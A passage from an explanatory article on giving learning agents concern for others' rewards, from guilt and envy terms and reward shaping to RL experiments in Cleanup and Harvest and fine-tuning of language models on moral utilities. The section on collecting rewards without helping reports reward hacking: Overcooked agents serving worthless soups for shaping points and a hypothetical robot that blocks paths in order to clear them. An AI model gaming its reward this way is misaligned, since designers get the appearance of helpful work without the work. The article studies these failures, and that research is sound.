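A guilt coefficient of 0.4 is equivalent to w = 2/3, the weight an agent needs to cooperate with a cooperator. The two utility functions differ when the other agent defects. If both agents defect, each gets 1 point, and an agent that switches to cooperating gets 0 points and falls 5 behind. No value of e or g makes switching worthwhile, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium and the game becomes a Stag Hunt.

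How much trust the agents then need depends on both coefficients. An agent prefers to cooperate if it thinks the other will do so with a probability of at least

(1 + 5e)/(5g + 5e − 1).

An agent with guilt g = 0.6 and no envy must be at least 50% sure that the other agent will cooperate before it cooperates itself. With envy e = 0.6 as well, it must be at least 80% sure. Fehr and Schmidt argue that most people feel more envy than guilt, though Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. If Fehr and Schmidt are right, a designer who copies human preferences gets agents that cooperate only when they are quite sure others will too.

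A single selfish member can stop a group from cooperating. In the original public goods game, everyone contributing is an equilibrium if all four agents have g of at least 0.5. Suppose instead that one agent is selfish and keeps its 10 points, so it ends with 25 and the other three end with 15 each. If one of those three withholds a point, it gains half a point and narrows its gap with the selfish agent by a point, but it also moves a point ahead of the other two contributors. If g is below 1 and e is at least as large as g, withholding always raises that contributor's utility.

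Envy can also support cooperation if agents can punish each other. Suppose B can give up 1 point to take 3 from A after both have chosen. If A defected while B cooperated, punishing changes their payoffs from 5 and 0 to 2 and −1. B's utility goes from −5e to −1 − 3e, which is higher if e is above 0.5. A selfish A that expects this will cooperate, because it gets 3 points by cooperating and only 2 by defecting. An agent with a positive weight on A's payoff would never punish A this way.

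The same dislike of being behind can stop an agent from helping even when it would lose very little. Suppose two agents have equal payoffs and one can give up 1 point so that the other gains 10. An agent with w above 0.1 would do so, but an agent with Fehr and Schmidt's utility function would refuse, because it would lose a point and fall 11 points behind. The function is therefore a poor choice for tasks in which the best outcome for the group is unequal.

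### Caring about the other agent's utility

If A is glad because B is happy, Jamison argues, A should respond to B's utility, since B's happiness may itself include concern for A. (Jamison allows that firms may be an exception, because they probably care about one another's profits and not about feelings.) For two agents with the same weight a, this gives two equations:

U_A = π_A + a·U_B
U_B = π_B + a·U_A

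Substituting the second into the first gives U_A = π_A + a·π_B + a²·U_A, and therefore

U_A = (π_A + a·π_B)/(1 − a²).

If a is between 0 and 1, dividing by 1 − a² only rescales A's utility, so A makes the same choices as an agent with w = a. The threshold for cooperation in the running game is again 2/3.

The factor 1/(1 − a²) comes from the agents' repeated reactions to each other. If both cooperate and a is 0.5, each starts with a utility of 3 and adds half of the other's 3, which gives 4.5. Because the other's utility has also risen to 4.5, each recalculates and gets 5.25, then 5.625, and so on towards 6. The limit is 30 at a = 0.9 and 300 at a = 0.99. At a = 1 there is no solution, because each agent's utility would have to be 3 more than the other's.

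When a is above 1, the equations have a solution again, but a useless one. At a = 2 the formula gives each agent −3 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect, and defecting becomes a dominant strategy, even though the agents care twice as much about each other's happiness as about their own points. Ray and Vohra's *Games of Love and Hate* (2020) calls the solution to a similar pair of equations absurd, and Jamison rules such cases out by accepting only utilities that the repeated reactions converge to. With 1 point each and a = 2, the reactions go 1, 3, 7, 15 and keep growing without limit instead of approaching −1. *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989), by the economist Ted Bergstrom, presents a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love each other and spaghetti. If their love is strong enough, the equations imply that both would prefer less spaghetti.

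Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, works out when such systems are well behaved for groups of any size. For two agents, the product of their weights must be below 1. For n agents who all put the same weight a on every other agent, each agent's weights must add up to less than 1, so a must be below 1/9 in a group of ten. Small weights have a large effect in such a group, because A cares about C both directly and through B, who also cares about C. The agents choose as if each put a weight of a/(1 − (n − 2)·a) on every other agent's payoff. With ten agents, a = 0.1 is equivalent to w = 0.5.

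An agent's choices can also depend on how much its partner cares. One of Jamison's types maximises half its own payoff plus half its partner's utility. A selfish partner's utility is just its payoff, so the caring agent counts both payoffs equally (w = 1). In the running game it would always cooperate, and end with 0 points while the selfish partner gets 5. If both agents are of the caring type, each has w = 0.5, which produces Chicken. Jamison explains that defecting does more harm to a selfish partner, because a caring partner takes some comfort in the defector's gain. A designer who wanted agents to protect themselves from selfish ones would want them to give selfish partners less weight than caring ones.

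Ray and Vohra prove a theorem about games in which each agent's utility depends on its own action and on the others' utilities. If the utility equations always have a single, stable solution and meet some technical conditions, every equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another. This holds whether the agents love or hate one another. The theorem doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where B's action directly changes A's points, whatever B's utility is. Ray and Vohra show that rewriting the Prisoner's Dilemma in their form means giving up either the single stable solution or the continuity of the functions.

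### Added rewards that cannot create cooperation

Designers of learning agents often add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. The extra rewards help an agent that would otherwise have to stumble on a whole sequence of correct actions before it earned anything. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

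F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. An agent that moves to a state with a higher potential receives a reward, and it pays the reward back when it moves down again.

Suppose a designer tries this in the running game, with γ = 1. The designer gives a potential of 2 to the state in which A has just cooperated, and 0 to every other state, including the end of the game. A receives 2 points when it cooperates and loses 2 when the game ends, so its total is the same as without shaping, and a selfish A still defects. In any longer game that starts and ends in states with fixed potentials, the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way.

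In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal for a single agent. They also proved that any other added reward may change the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this second result to designers who know certain things about how actions change the state. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Devlin and Kudenko, proves that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged when there are several agents.

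Mutual defection is the only equilibrium between selfish agents in the running game, so no choice of potentials can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. A term that creates cooperation there must change what is optimal. In games with several equilibria, potential-based shaping can still help by affecting which one the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko report in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that it can significantly improve the joint policy agents learn. In a Stag Hunt, it might lead them to hunt the stag. Fehr and Schmidt's utility function turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, so a designer could combine that function with shaping.

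### When concern for others lowers welfare

In the running game, a higher weight on others never lowers the total payoff at the equilibria in which nobody chooses at random, but in some other games it does. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (Kenneth Corts, 2006) describes two ways altruism can do harm. It can create a coordination problem that selfish agents don't have. Even without such a problem, agents that care about others but care more about themselves can end up with a lower total payoff than selfish agents. Two invented examples show how.

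Two drivers, A and B, each live at the start of a different road into town. Each road takes 10 minutes with one car and 20 minutes with two. Each driver can also take the other's road, but needs an extra 15 minutes to reach it. The table gives their travel times in minutes, A's first.

| | B takes own road | B takes A's road |
|---|---|---|
| A takes own road | 10, 10 | 20, 35 |
| A takes B's road | 35, 20 | 25, 25 |

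A selfish driver takes their own road whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium has a total travel time of 20 minutes. Now suppose each driver counts the other's time as much as their own, and each has taken the other's road. If A alone switched back, A would save 5 minutes, but the extra car would delay B by 10. A therefore stays put, B does the same for the same reason, and together they spend 50 minutes on the road. This is an equilibrium for any weight w of at least 0.5 on the other's time.

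The good outcome is also an equilibrium between the caring drivers, and they would be much more likely to reach it, because at w = 1 a driver takes the detour only if they are at least 87.5% sure that the other will. Altruism can therefore make a bad outcome stable in traffic, but this example gives no reason to expect that outcome to be common.

Corts's other problem can arise without bad luck. A donor has 10 points, and a recipient gets three times whatever the donor gives. The recipient also earns 21 points by working and nothing otherwise. The donor can pledge support in advance, which takes 1 point from the donor if the recipient works and all 10 if not. The table gives the donor's payoff first.

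| | Recipient works | Recipient does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Donor makes no pledge | 10, 21 | 10, 0 |
| Donor pledges support | 9, 24 | 0, 30 |

If both agents are selfish, the donor makes no pledge, the recipient works, and the total is 31. If both give the other's points a weight w between 1/3 and 2/3, the donor pledges, because each point given is worth 3 to the recipient. The recipient then stops working because it gains 6 points by doing so, while the donor's loss of 9 counts as only 4.5 to it at w = 0.5. This outcome is the only equilibrium, and its total of 30 is lower than the total for selfish agents. If w is above 2/3, the recipient keeps working and the total rises to 33. Economists call this kind of problem the Samaritan's dilemma.

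Each agent in this example improves matters by its own standards. The donor's pledge would raise the total if the recipient kept working, but it also changes the recipient's best action. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* traces the general problem to the way one player's best action can depend on what others do. When there is no such dependence, altruism raises the total, as one would expect. Otherwise, two selfish players can each get a higher payoff than two mildly caring ones, even in a game that treats both players alike and has only one equilibrium, in which both act alike.

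Concern for others can also weaken the threat of punishment. In a repeated game, selfish agents can keep each other cooperating by threatening to defect forever if the other defects. Agents with a weight in the range that produces Chicken would not carry out this threat, because they would rather cooperate with a defector than defect against one. They need a different punishment, such as requiring whoever defected to cooperate afterwards while the other agent defects.

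### Collecting the reward without helping

All the examples so far assume that agents receive the added term only when they do what the designer intended. But if a designer rewards an event because it usually helps, agents may learn to produce the event without helping. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of this kind to shaping rewards that were not potential-based. In one, an agent rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

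*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) describes an example from the cooperative video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make and deliver soup. In the layout used, a counter separates the cooks, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. Only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20 points. The simulator's built-in shaping also gives a cook 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for fetching a dish at a useful moment and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. A cook can start cooking before the recipe is complete and still get the 5 points for picking up the soup. Over 150 test episodes, the trained agents delivered 407 soups, 386 of which contained a single onion, and none earned the delivery reward.

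When worthless soups were penalised, the agents stopped making them but didn't deliver any good ones either. They began to deliver good soups after the reward program also gave both cooks credit when either put a useful ingredient in the pot. In the final version, the cook at the pot received 4.5 points per ingredient and the supplier received 1.5. To test how much this sharing mattered, Urgun and Gungor gave all 6 points to the cook at the pot. The team's total shaping reward stayed the same, but the supplier almost stopped supplying, and the return from deliveries fell by about 68 points, to 0.4. The 1.5 points were in effect an other-regarding term, because they rewarded the supplier for something the other cook did. A designer therefore has to decide who receives a reward for helping as well as what earns it. Urgun and Gungor note that this applies only to agents that learn from their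 own rewards, because the two versions are identical for agents that share a single team reward.

An agent could also create the problems it is rewarded for solving. Suppose a hypothetical warehouse robot earns 2 points each time it clears an obstacle from another robot's path and loses 1 point for the effort. If it loses nothing by dropping a box in the other robot's way, it gains a net point each time it drops a box and picks it up again. It is credited with more and more helpful acts while it keeps the other robot waiting.

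How well this trick works depends on the form of the added term. Suppose the other robot loses 3 points when its path is blocked and recovers them once the path is clear. A robot with a weight w on the other's total payoff gains nothing by blocking and clearing the path, and loses a point for the effort. A robot with Fehr and Schmidt's utility function that has fewer points than the other gains instead from dropping the box and leaving it in the path, because the gap between them shrinks by up to 3 points.

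Potential-based shaping would make the loop worthless, because the robot would lose as much for every block as it gained for every clearance. But it leaves the equilibria unchanged, so it would also give a selfish agent no new reason to cooperate in the running game. A designer can keep the protection against loops and still reward cooperation by adding w times every change in the other agent's points, positive or negative, to the agent's reward and letting it keep the balance at the end. These rewards add up to w times the other agent's total gain, which is the weight on payoffs from the previous section. The designer has to measure the other agent's payoff, which a fixed bonus doesn't require, and an agent that can tamper with the measurement can still collect the reward without helping.

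## Learning agents trained to value others' rewards

The thresholds derived so far assume agents that know the payoffs and pick the best action. A learning agent has to discover which behaviour earns the most reward while the other agents are also learning. An other-regarding term can change which behaviour that is, as it can for agents that know the payoffs. It can also change how quickly agents discover that behaviour, or which of several equilibria they reach.

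Researchers at Facebook and DeepMind tested both effects in small simulated games between 2017 and 2020, and later work builds on those tests. In most of these experiments, the agents were still receiving the added term while the researchers measured cooperation. Language models, by contrast, receive the term only during training, and the trained policy then plays without it.

### Starting beliefs in the Stag Hunt

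The Stag Hunt is an easy test, since selfish agents that trust each other already cooperate. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used a version in which foraging always earns 1 point and two agents that hunt together earn 2 points each. The stag gores a lone hunter, which gets a lower score, g, that they varied. Their prosocial agents maximise the average of both agents' rewards, which is equivalent to w = 1.

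Suppose each agent starts with an estimate of how likely its partner is to hunt, chooses the best action given that estimate, and adjusts it after seeing what the partner did. A selfish agent hunts if its estimate is at least

(1 − g)/(2 − g).

If a lone hunter loses 1 point (g = −1), the threshold is 2/3. Two selfish agents that each start out thinking there is a 60% chance the other will hunt therefore forage. Each sees the other forage and trusts it less, so they never hunt.

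With these payoffs, a prosocial agent's threshold is exactly half that of a selfish agent, or 1/3 when g is −1. Foraging while the partner hunts is now worth 0 instead of 1, because the agent counts its partner's injury. Hunting alone is worth 0 instead of −1, because the partner still has its mushrooms. Two prosocial agents that each start out believing there is a 60% chance the other will hunt do so straight away. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any game of this type, making either agent care more about the other's reward enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting.

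One prosocial agent can be enough to get a pair hunting together. Suppose A is prosocial, B is selfish, and each starts with a 60% estimate that the other will hunt. In the first round A hunts and B forages, so A's estimate falls and B's rises. B starts hunting once its estimate passes 67%, while A gives up only below 33%, so if they learn at the same speed, B starts long before A stops. In simulations, pairs with one prosocial agent did almost as well as pairs with two, though neither kind hunted together every time. The method depends on a partner that learns. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that an agent does better to be selfish if its partner cannot adapt, and that in a Prisoner's Dilemma the partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

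Larger groups gave weaker results. Peysakhovich and Lerer connected five agents in a network and had each choose one action to play against all its neighbours. In a star, four outer agents play only with the central agent and see only its choice. Making the central agent prosocial made joint hunting much more likely. When all five played with one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

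In the weak-link game, five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. Groups coordinated poorly even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiple was high. This may be because, when everyone is at the same low effort, an agent that tries harder lowers its own reward and benefits nobody until the other four follow, so concern for them gives it no reason to go first.

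Whether one prosocial agent helps also depends on what the agents try early on. In one grid game, an agent can grab a young plant for 1 point or wait until it ripens, when picking it gives both agents 2 points. Agents that move at random often walk over ripe plants, and one prosocial agent helped in this game. In another game, a stag chases whichever agent is nearer. An agent that moves at random usually meets the stag while its partner is elsewhere, so it learns to stay away before it discovers that hunting together is rewarded. One prosocial agent made little difference in that game.

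### Guilt and envy in groups of five

Hughes and colleagues tested Fehr and Schmidt's guilt and envy terms on groups of five agents, in two games that have since become standard. In Cleanup, apples worth 1 point each grow in a field only if agents clear waste from the water supply, and agents earn nothing for clearing it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and never grow back in an area where agents have taken them all. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

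Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs, but in these games rewards arrive at different times. Comparing rewards moment by moment would make an agent look richer than the others only at the instant it ate an apple. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals of reward. At each step, an agent's total shrinks by a fixed percentage and gains any new reward, and every agent can see all five totals.

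The fading totals make the coefficients hard to compare with those for a single game. The best results came from an envy coefficient of 5 and a guilt coefficient of 0.05, while the running Prisoner's Dilemma example requires a guilt coefficient of at least 0.4. With fading totals, guilt can reduce an agent's reward at every step until the apple has faded from its total. If the total kept 97.5% of its value per step, for example, one apple's contributions would sum to 40 over time. At a coefficient of 0.05, the resulting guilt would subtract 2 points from the reward of an agent that stayed ahead of everyone, twice what it gained by eating the apple.

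Selfish agents failed to cooperate in either game. The effect of the added terms depended on the game.

| Added term | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | large improvement when all five agents have it | small improvement when all five agents have it |
| Envy | no improvement | large improvement, even if only one agent in five has it |

In Cleanup, two of the five guilty agents regularly cleared large amounts of waste. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt, because it produces apples for the others. Envy leads agents to fine each other, which does little to teach anyone to clean.

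Fines suit Harvest better because the game requires agents to hold back. A single envious agent fined those who took too many apples, and the group learned to leave enough to grow back. Hughes and colleagues report that the fines consumed huge amounts of the points gained, so the rise in apples eaten overstates the rise in social welfare. Guilt avoids this waste, but guilty agents are easy to exploit, and most of the group must have the guilt term for it to work.

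Hughes and colleagues also tested whether guilty agents would help another agent when doing so could only lower their own material payoff. They put two agents in separate rooms, with all the apples in one room. The agent in that room could press a button to send any uneaten apples to the other. Selfish agents had no reason to press it and did not, while guilty agents pressed it significantly more often. The guilt term was active in all these experiments, so they don't show what the agents would have done without it.

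### Bringing distant consequences forward

In Cleanup and Harvest, selfish agents eventually hurt themselves, because their behaviour makes the apples run out. To learn from this, an agent has to connect the loss with something it did many steps earlier, a problem called temporal credit assignment. Guilt shortens the delay by penalizing an agent that takes too much as soon as it gets ahead of the others, long before the shortage.

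To test this explanation, Hughes and colleagues gave agents the same term after a delay. Delayed guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer produced effective policing in Harvest. The delay should have mattered much less if the term worked only by making selfishness less rewarding overall. A delayed penalty is also harder to learn from, so the test does not completely separate the two effects. It does show that a term can fail to change a learning agent's behavior even if it would change the behavior of an agent with perfect foresight.

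A designer therefore has to consider when the agent receives the term for others' rewards, as well as how large it is. In theory, adding w times the other agents' total payoff at the end of a long game gives the same incentive as adding it step by step, but agents may learn nothing from the delayed version.

### Lazy agents

A simpler approach is to give every agent the group's total reward, or an equal share of it, so that they all have the same objective. But some may stop contributing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

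Sharing rewards can slow learning because each agent receives reward whatever it does. If seven agents share all apples equally, an agent earns a seventh of a point for each apple it picks and the same for each apple the other six pick. Most of its reward is unrelated to its latest action, which makes it hard for the learning algorithm to distinguish useful actions from useless ones. Peysakhovich and Lerer likewise warn that prosocial rewards vary more and may slow learning when an agent has little influence over others' payoffs. Other-regarding terms can also speed up learning, as guilt did in Cleanup.

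A related problem appeared among agents that placed no value on their own reward. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. They gave each agent a target angle representing how reward should be divided between itself and the average of the others. A target of 0° gives everything to the agent, 45° divides the reward equally, and 90° gives everything to the others. Each agent lost reward in proportion to how far the actual division was from its target.

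This term depends only on how agents divide the reward. An agent that has a target of 90° and no apples is equally close to its target whether the others have 1 apple or 100. The table shows average results in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. An equality score of 1 means that every agent earned the same.

| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
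|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniformly altruistic populations earned a high total reward, but a few agents received most of it. Some agent has to eat the apples for the group to earn reward, and each altruist placed more value on another agent eating them than on eating them itself. The agents therefore specialised, so most worked for the group and a few collected the reward. McKee and colleagues describe this as a variant of the lazy agent problem, and note that it is not visible in the total reward.

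McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations do better when the measure takes equality into account. The median agent's return was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. But the design does not isolate the effect of mixing, because they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the most successful mixed populations also differ from every uniform one in their average target. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, mixing made little difference. Both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup, and in HarvestPatch they differed by about 100 points, less than half the standard deviation among the mixed populations.

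The targets did shape individual behaviour. McKee and colleagues ran 100 evaluation games in each environment with a trained mixed population. Agents with higher targets cleaned more and were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch. They also tended to leave for the river while they could still see apples, instead of waiting for the orchard to empty.

### Evolving the added term

Hughes and colleagues found their coefficients by trying many values. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) instead used simulated evolution to find the term added to an agent's reward. A very small neural network computed this term from the recent rewards of all five players. Agents learned to play under each network's incentives, while selection and random mutation slowly changed the networks.

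When each agent had its own reward network and selection favoured the agents that earned most, evolution produced little cooperation. The group's total in Cleanup stayed around zero, the same as with no added reward term. In Harvest, the total rose only moderately above the roughly 400 points that agents get by grabbing apples as fast as they can. An agent whose network makes it value others' rewards earns less than a selfish agent in the same group, so selection removes the network.

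Two changes to the process solved this. The first matched agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so that cooperators met cooperators. Matching had no effect on agents without reward networks, so it could not replace the added term. The second change gave all five players the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total reward. Even with random matching, cooperation then reached the level Hughes and colleagues had achieved with a hand-designed term.

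The evolved terms differed between the games. In Cleanup it was enough for agents to value other agents' rewards. In Harvest the network developed two strong components with opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues think may have helped agents guard against others taking too much. This agrees with the earlier finding that guilt works in Cleanup and envy in Harvest.

In this experiment, agents were trained on the added reward and also received its latest value as an input when choosing what to do next. Removing the added reward after training would therefore take away information that the policy uses, as well as the incentive.

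### How much concern learning agents need

The self-interest level, the largest share of its own reward that an agent can keep while cooperation stays rational, originally applied only to games with a payoff table. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates it for games that unfold over many steps. Seven agents first learn to maximise their own rewards, then exchange increasing shares of reward as training continues. This is a demanding test, because agents that learn to cooperate after starting out selfish would probably do so from other starting points too.

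The games were newer versions of Harvest and Cleanup. Each row in the table gives the average total reward over five training runs, and the last column converts the share into a weight on each other agent's reward.

| Game | Share of own reward kept | Total reward | Equivalent w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 33% | 295 | 0.33 |
| Commons Harvest | 29% | 540 | 0.4 |
| Commons Harvest | 25% | 510 | 0.5 |
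| Clean Up | 33% | 3,646 | 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 29% | 4,173 | 0.4 |
| Clean Up | 25% | 4,613 | 0.5 |
| Clean Up | 22% | 4,289 | 0.6 |

Agents in Commons Harvest needed a weight between 0.33 and 0.4, and agents in Clean Up needed one between 0.4 and 0.5. Both ranges are below the 2/3 required in the running example of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each setting had only five runs, so the exact figures could shift.

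More concern for others than this brought no further gain. In a second experiment, Willis and colleagues trained agents with no prior experience of other agents together at a fixed share. In both games, the self-interest level gave better results than an equal team reward. They suggest that agents with a larger stake in their own reward learn more easily which of their actions matter, and this may reduce the lazy agent problem.

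Without any exchange, groups of two to four agents kept the apples in Commons Harvest growing, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches because each agent bore a smaller share of the damage it caused.

In Clean Up, one agent learned to clean full time. It ate no apples and got its reward from a share of what the others earned by eating them. This works because the agents transfer rewards to each other. If a designer instead made each agent's utility function include the others' rewards, with no transfers, the same cleaner would have a high utility but a material payoff of 0.

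After training, Willis and colleagues also combined selfish and cooperative policies from Commons Harvest in the same group, with no further learning. An additional agent always earned more with a selfish policy, no matter how many of the others cooperated. The cooperative agents had therefore learned behavior that earned them less than a selfish policy would have, and they continued it without the exchange of rewards.

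A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 points that all five agents share. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the new ones. Selfish agents should therefore prefer green, even though red gives them more immediately. Yet they learned to eat red unless the researchers introduced the players one at a time, and sharing rewards did not help. Agents that appear too selfish to cooperate may therefore not have learned what is in their own interest.

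Most of these methods require agents to see one another's rewards, but *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) does not. Its agents observe what others do and what happens to them, then estimate others' rewards from their own in similar situations. These estimates work as well as the true rewards in some cases but not in others. One risk is that an agent will misjudge what helps others if they want different things than it does. Which term to use also remains an open question. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism with fairness.

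### Teaching a language model a utility function

A designer can also use a utility function to train an agent without giving it any reward. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, calculated what an agent with a given utility function would do and trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to give the same answers. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on worked examples. The model received no reward at any stage, and it played the games without the utility function.

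One version of the model learned from a purely self-interested utility function. The other learned from a "moral" one based on Kant's idea that people should act as they would want everyone to act. The moral function gives weight κ to what the agent would earn if the other player behaved the same way, and weight 1 − κ to what the agent actually expects to earn. The training examples used κ = 0.5.

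The moral function contains no term for the other player's payoff, so it is not other-regarding in the sense used so far. It can still produce cooperation. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that expects B to cooperate with probability p loses 1 + p points by cooperating. In the imagined case where both act alike, it gains R − P = 2. Cooperating is rational if

κ ≥ (1 + p)/(3 + p),

which is 1/3 if B is certain to defect and 1/2 if B is certain to cooperate.

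Each version of the model trained on only 400 examples, all of them Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move. Each example contained the payoffs, the calculation and the answer. The table compares their results with those of the original GPT-4o and of people in an earlier experiment, averaged over six sets of payoffs for each game. In the Trust Game, one player can invest, and the other then returns part of the proceeds or keeps everything.

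| | People | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mover cooperates | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Second mover cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Second mover cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust Game: second player returns money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |

The moral version's high cooperation rate is weak evidence, because GPT-4o cooperated just as often before the training. The moral version's response to the payoffs is better evidence. With T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, it returned cooperation only 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the original model. If both players cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second, and each is equally likely to move first, they average 50 points, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. An agent that asks what would happen if everyone acted alike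 should notice this. Instructing the original model to be self-interested or moral did not make it respond to the payoffs in this way.

The self-interested version learned its function less well. As intended, it never cooperated as second mover, but it always cooperated as first mover, even though this was a mistake given its stated beliefs about the other player. Lu and colleagues suspect the examples caused this, because first-mover cooperation was the right answer in many of them. The model also returned money in the Trust Game 55% of the time, which a selfish agent would never do. In the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other can refuse, it turned down every offer of 15 points, although refusing left it with 10.

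Lu and colleagues then estimated which utility function best fitted each model's choices. For the moral version, they found a κ of 0.41, close to the intended 0.5, and a guilt coefficient of 0.44, although the examples contained no guilt. The original GPT-4o had a guilt coefficient of 0.61, so the training seems to have added a new preference while leaving much of an old one in place.

The two versions also behaved differently outside the training games. When asked about self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more people, the self-interested version became less willing to buy one if family members would be riding in it, while the moral version's answers stayed the same.

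Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices for two competing firms. The moral version charged less than the self-interested one, and when its instructions stressed competition, it charged less than the competitive price. Its utility function implies the opposite. A firm that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price should charge more than an ordinary competitor, because both firms profit from high prices. The training affected the model's pricing, but the model wasn't applying the formula. It may have learned a looser idea of moral behaviour that takes customers into account.

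### Moral rewards and their transfer to new situations

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning instead of worked examples. They had Gemma2-2b, a small language model from Google, play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and rewarded it according to a moral theory. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward penalised the model for breaking a rule, which was not to defect against a partner that had just cooperated. The researchers could also use moral rewards to retrain a model that had already learned to play selfishly. The rewards applied only during training.

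Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four other matrix games and found that some of the moral behaviour carried over. But the model with the utilitarian reward cooperated regardless of the payoffs, whereas a true utilitarian would cooperate only when that raised the total payoff. Its behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the labels for the two actions, so it may have partly learned to produce the label that meant "cooperate" during training.

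*MoralReason* (2025) criticises both projects for training models on actions while ignoring the reasoning behind them, and for staying within game theory. It adds that the games Tennant and colleagues used for testing were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had learned something general. The criticism about reasoning applies more to Tennant and colleagues than to Lu and colleagues, whose examples include the full calculation.

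*Pedagogical Games* offers stronger evidence of transfer. It trained a language model only on numerical games, with no moral language, and then tested it in interactive environments unrelated to the games. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%. The effect appeared only when the model trained on repeated public goods games whose complexity suited its ability. Two-player reciprocity games, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, did not produce it. One possible reason is that a model can do well in a two-player game by learning to copy its partner, which is of little use where there is no single partner.

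## Why a selfish agent might accept a changed utility function

Researchers chose the agents' rewards in all these experiments. A selfish agent that could choose its own utility function, or a selfish owner choosing one for it, would consider how a change affects its own material payoff. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, if only A gives B's points a weight of 0.7, A cooperates while a selfish B still defects, so A gets 0 points instead of 1. The table gives the points for each pair of weights, with A's first.

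| | B has w = 0 | B has w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A has w = 0 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| A has w = 0.7 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

These are the payoffs of the original game, so choosing a weight is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, and w = 0 is the dominant choice. It doesn't help A to show B its new utility function, because a selfish B defects against a cooperator too. (A lone prosocial agent can do better in a Stag Hunt, where its example may persuade a learning partner to hunt.)

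A selfish agent, A, can benefit from accepting a change to its utility function only if the change brings it something in return. A contract can guarantee that another agent, B, changes too, or A can pay B to cooperate. A can also benefit if B sees A's utility function and responds to it, or if agents with cooperative utility functions tend to meet each other.

### Contracts to share rewards

Willis and colleagues propose that agents sign a contract before the game. Under the contract, each agent keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the others. The table shows each agent's reward after the transfers if both keep 60%.

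| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points either way, because defecting earns 5 but 2 of them go to B. If B defects, A gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Lowering s to 0.55 leaves A with only 2.75 points for defecting against a cooperator, so cooperating is strictly better whatever B does. Both agents then cooperate, and each gets 3 points instead of 1.

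The contract changes how many points each agent receives, but each still cares only about its own points. Signing is safe because the contract binds both agents or neither. If A refuses, both get 1 point, as they would have without a contract.

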